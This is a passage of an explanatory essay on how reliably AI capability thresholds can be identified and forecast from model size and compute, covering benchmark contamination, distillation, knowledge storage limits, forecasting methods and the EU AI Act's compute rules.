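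The line accounts for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.912), but R² is a poor measure of the error in the rate. If the line were fitted to ten record-setting models, for example, a 95% interval for the halving time would run from about 2.5 to 4.2 months. The choice of models and tests also adds uncertainty. On MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues found a halving time of 4.7 months before the release of ChatGPT and 3.1 months after it.

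Direct comparisons between pairs of models give an even wider range:

| Comparison | Reduction in size | Time | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to MiniCPM 2.4B, similar scores | 2.9× | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| PaLM 540B to Phi-3-mini, above 60% on MMLU | 142× | 24 months | 3.4 months |
| Chinchilla 70B to Phi-3-mini, above 60% on MMLU | 18× | 25 months | 6 months |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 base models, similar scores | 1.8× to 2.3× | 7 months | 6 to 9 months |

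The 142-fold reduction comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025*, an annual review of the field, which lists PaLM as the smallest model above 60% in 2022. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% that year with 70 billion parameters, and starting from Chinchilla instead nearly doubles the halving time. The fastest rate in the table also deserves some caution, because MiniCPM comes from ModelBest, a company that employs several of Xiao's co-authors.

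The Chinese team's trend follows the best model for its size at each date, so a typical new model will be below it. But the conclusion about the 2022 threshold hardly depends on the exact rate. The size needed for a fixed score would fall from 100 billion to 10 billion parameters in about a year if it halved every 3.5 months, and in two and a half years if it halved every nine months.

Compute requirements have fallen too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the model with the least training compute that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, a low threshold given that guessing among ten options would score 10%. The minimum fell from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a factor of 50. But Nvidia made Minitron by pruning a larger model. Since 10^21.4 FLOP is only enough to train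 a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, the figure probably leaves out the compute used to train the original.

### Test questions in the training data

Small models may have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that remembers an answer doesn't have to reason. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, but they warn that developers now also mix similar material into pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that models small enough for a single gaming graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, but says the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular tests.

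One can check whether a model has memorized the questions by changing the names and numbers in each one and recalculating the answer, or by writing new questions. The model's score should stay about the same if it solves the problems, and drop if it relies on memorized ones.

Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tested models on newly generated questions. Each question came with documents about a fictional person or company. The model had to work out a hidden string by combining facts from different places, such as a relative's name and year of birth. Llama 3 8B solved 5 of 15 problems, and the older Llama 2 13B solved 1. With so few problems, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The gap was clearer when each model played three roles in turn (extracting facts, proposing a rule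 and generating guesses). Llama 3 8B then solved 12 of 15, and Llama 2 13B solved 3.

The smaller model can't have remembered these answers, so better training must have made up for its size. But Steele and Katz tested no dense model above 13 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that an 8-billion model can match the large models of 2022. They also fitted a curve to estimate a threshold for this kind of reasoning, at about 50 billion active parameters. The estimate depends on a single result, taken from other work, for a 70-billion model, and they call it highly speculative. It could easily become the next threshold that people repeat without its caveats.

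An exam's date gives another partial check for leaked solutions. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, less than three months before the release of Qwen3, so leaks had little time to raise the original models' scores of 10.6 to 20.9. The later 4-billion-parameter release scored 47.4, but it came out after the questions had been online for months, so some of its gain could come from exposure to them.

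Comparing public and private tests suggests how large the inflation might be. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 tests and finds that open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. The four extra months could come from training on public questions, or the private tests may measure different skills. If small models had the same advantage, four months at a halving time of 3.5 months would make them look about 2.2 times larger than they are. That would matter when comparing a 4-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion one, but it would be too small an effect to defend a threshold of 100 billion.

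### Small models that learned from large ones

A defender of the threshold could accept all these scores but argue that they depend on a large model having existed first. If Qwen3-4B reasons well only because it was distilled from a 235-billion-parameter model, the capability may still have to appear at scale before anyone can transfer it to a smaller one.

Objecting that the small model was distilled from a larger one replaces a claim about what a network of a given size can do with one about how developers first discover a capability. Distillation adds no parameters to the small model, so if the model solves the problems, its size is sufficient.

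The objection is partly right as a claim about discovery. Earlier models generated the synthetic data in Qwen3's pretraining, so even its base models are not independent of larger ones. QwQ-32B was trained directly with reinforcement learning, but its pretraining data may still have included other models' output.

PaLM 62B is still the cleanest counterexample, because Google trained it in 2022 on ordinary text, not on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. Its gain on GSM8K puts the threshold for models trained this way at no more than 62 billion parameters. The evidence that models below 10 billion parameters can do hard maths comes from models that did learn from a larger one, so it doesn't show whether a developer could have reached the capability at that size without one.

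### Facts take up room

Some capabilities are harder to reproduce in smaller models. A model can use one method to solve any number of equations, but it can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store that year. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggested in 2022 that answering questions without looking anything up might require enough parameters to hold the knowledge in compressed form.

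Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites two estimates of how much a parameter can hold, about 2 bits in experiments with artificial facts and about 3.6 bits in GPT-style models. At 2 bits, a 4-billion-parameter model could store at most 1 gigabyte of facts and GPT-3 about 44 gigabytes. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, since there are roughly 500 possibilities and 2^9 is 512. In general,

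smallest possible number of parameters = bits of knowledge required / bits per parameter

If a test required 200 billion bits of unrelated facts, a model would need 100 billion parameters if each stored 2 bits, or 56 billion if each stored 3.6. No training method could lower this limit further unless the model could look things up.

Li tested whether this limit also applies to newer models. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. He then compared the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, with an R² of 0.91.

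He then compared 100 models with different release dates, allowing for size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, or about 1.6 points a year. The 95% interval for the monthly rise was −0.04 to +0.33, so there may have been no improvement. If factual knowledge followed the same trend as capability density, accuracy should have risen by 1.29 points a month, or about 15 points a year.

How Li chose the questions may have favoured this result. He dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which removes some of the evidence against a steady link between capability and knowledge. He also chose questions that can't be answered by reasoning. The result is about rare facts, while most exams mix facts with reasoning.

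Small models do better on some exams than on others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated that, in the most recent period it covered, a 13-billion-parameter model could score at most about 94% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro estimate isn't a firm ceiling, since the Qwen team reports 69.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, though probably under different test conditions. In the Qwen3-VL results, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters barely changed the AIME score but raised the MMLU-Pro score by 4.5 points, as one would expect if MMLU-Pro depends more on stored knowledge.

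Whether a task requires factual knowledge also affects how to count the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. In Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' scores, and active parameters explained 41%. Steele and Katz suggest that active parameters matter more for reasoning. Their evidence is that Mixtral, with 47 billion total parameters and about 12 billion active, solved 8 of their 15 problems when it played the three roles. But the two dense models, with 8 and 13 billion parameters, solved 12 and 3 respectively, so Mixtral's result is compatible with almost any size in that range.

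Even for facts, where size does set a limit, Li's results show no jump near 100 billion parameters. He models accuracy at each level of obscurity as an S-shaped curve that rises at a larger model size for rarer facts. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a fact's frequency in the training data determines how large a model must be to memorise it. The average of the curves across all seven levels is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic size axis, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points.

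## Decide what the threshold can be used for

Developers might use a threshold that passes the earlier checks to forecast what their next model will be able to do, and governments might use it to write rules for models above a certain size. A forecast is useful only if it is accurate, but a rule can work with a rough number as long as developers and officials can agree on which side of it a model falls.

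### What counts as a forecast

A forecast has to be made from smaller models before anyone tests the larger one. The 2022 thresholds aren't forecasts, because researchers read them off curves that already included the models that succeeded.

Howe, who forecast when induction would appear during training, further requires a forecast to include an interval that contains the true answer as often as promised. The forecaster must also count false alarms in runs where the capability never appears, and test the finished rule on new runs without adjusting it.

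Howe's results show why a high correlation is not enough. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs as accurately as one based on an attention head, but it typically gave 50 steps' notice instead of 975, so it was detecting the change as it happened. The attention-head rule, tested on an artificial language designed to make it fail, raised a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not form. Adding a requirement for early signs of copying removed the false alarms.

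When the forecast is about a larger model, the advance notice can be measured as the training compute of the first model that succeeds divided by that of the largest model used to make the forecast. False alarms also matter, because someone who predicts that 20 abilities will appear at 100 billion parameters and reports only the five that do has given very little evidence that their forecasts are reliable.

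### Fine-tuning small models to find the jump early

The hardest case is a task on which every existing model scores at chance, because a flat line gives no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by training small models further on the task itself. A model that fails with a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of them. Fine-tuning therefore moves the jump to weaker models, and more examples move it further. The method has four steps:

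1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, and record the pretraining loss L of each.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples, D, and test the results.
3. Fit a line with one bend to all the scores: score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E(D), then rises with slope A.
4. Describe how the bend moves with E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, and calculate where it would be if D were only the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

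Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. With ordinary prompting, the 3-billion model stayed at or near chance on all four throughout its training, while the two larger models rose above it. The researchers made their predictions from the 3-billion model alone. On every test, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

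They then left out more and more of the later copies to see how early the method would have worked.

| Test | Compute of the first successful model, relative to the largest model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× |

These figures give the earliest successful prediction. On GSM8K, a later prediction, made with more data, narrowly missed the 0.1-nat limit.

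This range is too short to span most of the gaps between the models of 2022, including the nearly eightfold increase in compute from PaLM 8B to PaLM 62B. A forecast that extended to four times the compute of PaLM 8B would have covered PaLM models of up to about 32 billion parameters. Google could have used it to anticipate a gain that began below that size, but not one that began at 50 billion.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16%. After fine-tuning the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, they predicted that success with ordinary prompting would most likely begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The forecast applies only to larger models trained on the same data as LLaMA 2.

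The APPS forecast also shows that 0.1 nats is a generous margin. The predicted bend was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, and reaching it would take a model more than four times as large. An error of 0.1 nats could therefore change the predicted size by more than a factor of two.

The method requires training examples for the task, which may not exist. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on a separate validation set. To apply the method to a dangerous capability, a developer would have to train a model to have that capability, although a small model would be enough.

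It also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which can fail when the training text differs. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of Llama 2 7B further on Basque, one with 20% English mixed in. The two copies predicted Basque text almost equally well, so a forecast based on their Basque loss would have been the same for both. But the copy trained with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other copy's scores never rose much. The copy trained without English had quickly lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

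### Why wrong options spoil the forecast

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the next model will assign a 40% probability to the correct option in a four-option question. This is not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

| How the other 60% is divided | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
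| Evenly | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Right | 0.48 |
| Mostly on one option | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | Wrong | 0.62 |

The forecaster can be sure of a right answer only if the correct option gets more than half of the probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters using five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute under different scoring methods.

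For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Dividing this probability by the total probability of the listed options, as the usual scoring does, reduced that share to only about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

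Dividing by the total makes scores much harder to predict from scale because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 4% to 8%, but raise that of the most likely wrong answer from 3% to 10%. The remaining probability goes to text that isn't among the options. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice as much probability, because it now gives the wrong answer more.

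On several benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel out over many questions, because the result on each question depends on whether one particular wrong option becomes more probable than the right one.

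The Brier score did not solve the problem, since it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. This limits the argument that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made in 2023, a year before they worked on this study. Switching to the Brier score can remove a jump from a curve without making the next point predictable.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they measured correlations and made no forecasts, so they have not shown that this works. Their results explain where errors come from but not how large they would be.

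Another approach is to separate questions by difficulty. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which scores on hard questions fell with scale before they rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends could cancel, leaving the overall score flat until both turned upwards. Fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions predicted the later rise better than fitting one S-shaped curve to all the questions. But the method relied on earlier results to sort the questions and locate the threshold, so it may do worse on a new task.

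### How often task scores follow a curve

A simple curve often fails to describe the scores at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 tasks from an earlier study of loss and task performance. They asked whether each task followed a curve of the form

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth, predictable way. On the other 28, the scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or stayed flat and then jumped.

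The 39% is the share of cases where a curve fit well to results that researchers already had. It isn't a success rate for forecasts, because a curve can fit those results and still mispredict the next model's score. The figure may also understate how often scores are predictable, since a short test can produce noisy scores and a different formula may predict an S-shaped curve.

The same task can look predictable in one study and not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that the trends differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

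Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether loss was measured on web text or program code. Researchers who report a threshold in loss therefore have to specify which text they measured it on.

Better experiments can make the loss itself more predictable. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step moves the parameters. They could not find a reliable curve with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 the curve accurately predicted the larger models' loss.

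Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore tends to hurt small models more, which makes a scaling curve exaggerate the benefit of size.

Extrapolating much further was unreliable even with good settings. Curves fitted to separate sets of runs agreed near the tested sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because they gave different estimates of the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became. Lourie and colleagues treat loss as a stand-in for capability only when the training data stays the same. Their method can show which design reaches a given loss with the least compute, but not what a model with that loss can do.

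### What to track before a jump

Forecasts reach much further once small models have begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues contrast their own reach of about four times the compute with the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for tasks on which the smaller models already scored above chance. A forecaster should therefore look for measures that rise above zero before the official score does:

- **The probability of the correct answer.** On multiple-choice questions, record the probability of the strongest wrong option as well, because the gap between the two decides the result.
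- **Partial success.** Count correct steps or correct parts of the answer, and check that the count beats what guessing would give.
- **Success in many attempts.** If a program can check the answers, sampling until the model succeeds, as Hu and colleagues did, can reveal a success rate far below 1%.
- **The score after fine-tuning.** A small model that improves with a few hundred examples may be closer to the jump than its ordinary score suggests.

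Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure partial success without having the model write anything. They give it a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model. At each token, they record, for example, whether the solution's next token is among the model's five most probable ones, or how evenly the model spreads its probability. They then average over the solution, giving more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones. Ten measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 possible signals. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the right next step once it has the earlier ones.

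They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten multiple-choice tests, they chose a signal and fitted a curve using the first 80,000 training steps. They then predicted the score after 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. The table gives the errors in percentage points for five of the tests and the average error across all ten.

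| Test | Signal from expert solutions | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new signals cut the average error by more than half, but they gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues call their method comparable to the others on the other five, but its errors of 5 points on ARC Easy and 7 on OpenBookQA make that hard to accept. They followed a single model through its training and say it is an open question whether the curves hold across model sizes. A forecaster can use these signals to watch for progress, but nobody has shown that they can predict the size at which a capability will appear.

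A forecast should also give a probability, because the random seed can determine whether a particular run learns a task at all, as Baherwani and colleagues found. Later results can count for or against a forecast such as "a 70% chance that a 100-billion-parameter model will solve at least 20% of these problems," but not "reasoning emerges at 100 billion."

### Parameters and compute in the EU AI Act

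The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses parameters and training compute for different purposes. The parameter count helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", a label that brings basic duties such as documentation. Under Recital 98, models with "at least a billion of parameters" should count as having significant generality if they learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, as language models do when they predict the next token. A recital guides how courts and officials read a law but creates no duties, and the Act's binding definition of a general-purpose model contains no number.

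The EU AI Act uses training compute to help decide which general-purpose AI models face stricter duties. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

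| | One billion parameters | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | A guide to whether the model is general-purpose | A presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities |
| Can other evidence outweigh it? | Yes, because the definition depends on what the model can do | Yes, if the provider shows that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| Who can change it? | Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act | The Commission, by a delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

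The compute figure is easier to revise. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can't rewrite the recital, but it can publish guidelines on how it will apply the definition. Its July 2025 guidelines use compute instead of parameters, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video.

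The guidelines describe 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens. A model can still be above one figure and below the other. Qwen3-0.6B has fewer than a billion parameters but took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while PaLM 8B has 8 billion parameters but took only 0.37 × 10^23.

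The Act's two figures, one billion parameters and 10^25 FLOP, do not come from the evidence on emergence near 100 billion parameters. One billion is a hundredth of that size, and training PaLM 540B, the largest model in the chain-of-thought experiment, took only about a quarter of 10^25 FLOP. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would cross the compute threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

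Compute is the better basis for a rule in most respects. It reflects both model size and training length, whereas a developer could avoid a limit of 100 billion parameters by training a 99-billion-parameter model for longer. Lawmakers would also have to specify whether a parameter limit counts total or active parameters. The Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which a parameter count would miss. However, anyone with a copy of the model can count its parameters, while officials have to rely on the developer's records to check compute.

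### A trigger for testing

The strongest reason to use a crude threshold is that developers know in advance whether they will cross it. They can estimate training compute from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, but they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. The AI Act relies on this advance knowledge when it requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that they will meet it.

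Mistakes are also less serious if crossing the threshold leads only to testing. Testing a harmless model takes some of its developer's time and money, but a dangerous model below the threshold might go untested, which is a reason to set the threshold low. If a capability was missing at 8 billion parameters and present at 62 billion, a threshold meant to catch the first model that has it should be just above 8 billion. A threshold at 62 billion would miss any model in between that has the capability, and one at 100 billion would also miss the 62-billion-parameter model already known to have it.

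Model size is a reasonable first filter because it predicts test scores well across large groups of models. Some statistical methods are meant to find the abilities behind benchmark scores. Kearns (2025) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main "ability" these methods extract is often little more than a stand-in for model size.

The same finding is a reason not to treat size as a measure of capability. Larger models generally score higher, but that trend can't show what a particular model can do. PaLM 62B, for example, outperformed two larger models on 14 tasks. Instruction tuning and similar methods can also change performance substantially without changing pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes.

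A fixed threshold also becomes less protective as smaller models improve. Qwen3-32B took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, which is below the EU's threshold, yet it solves far more GSM8K problems than PaLM 540B did. A lower threshold would cover more models like Qwen3-32B, but also more that pose little risk.

The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP as well. The Commission can consider the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the results of capability tests and the number of users, among other criteria. Someone has to notice that a model below the threshold deserves attention, so the Act also lets a panel of independent scientific experts alert the Commission.

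A benchmark score is an imperfect measure of capability. Besides leaked questions, Kearns points to mistakes in answer keys and to sharp changes in score when someone rewords a question. A low score can be just as misleading when the purpose is to rule out a danger. Before accepting a zero as evidence that a model is safe, a regulator should check how many questions and attempts the test included and whether anyone tried fine-tuning the model on the task.
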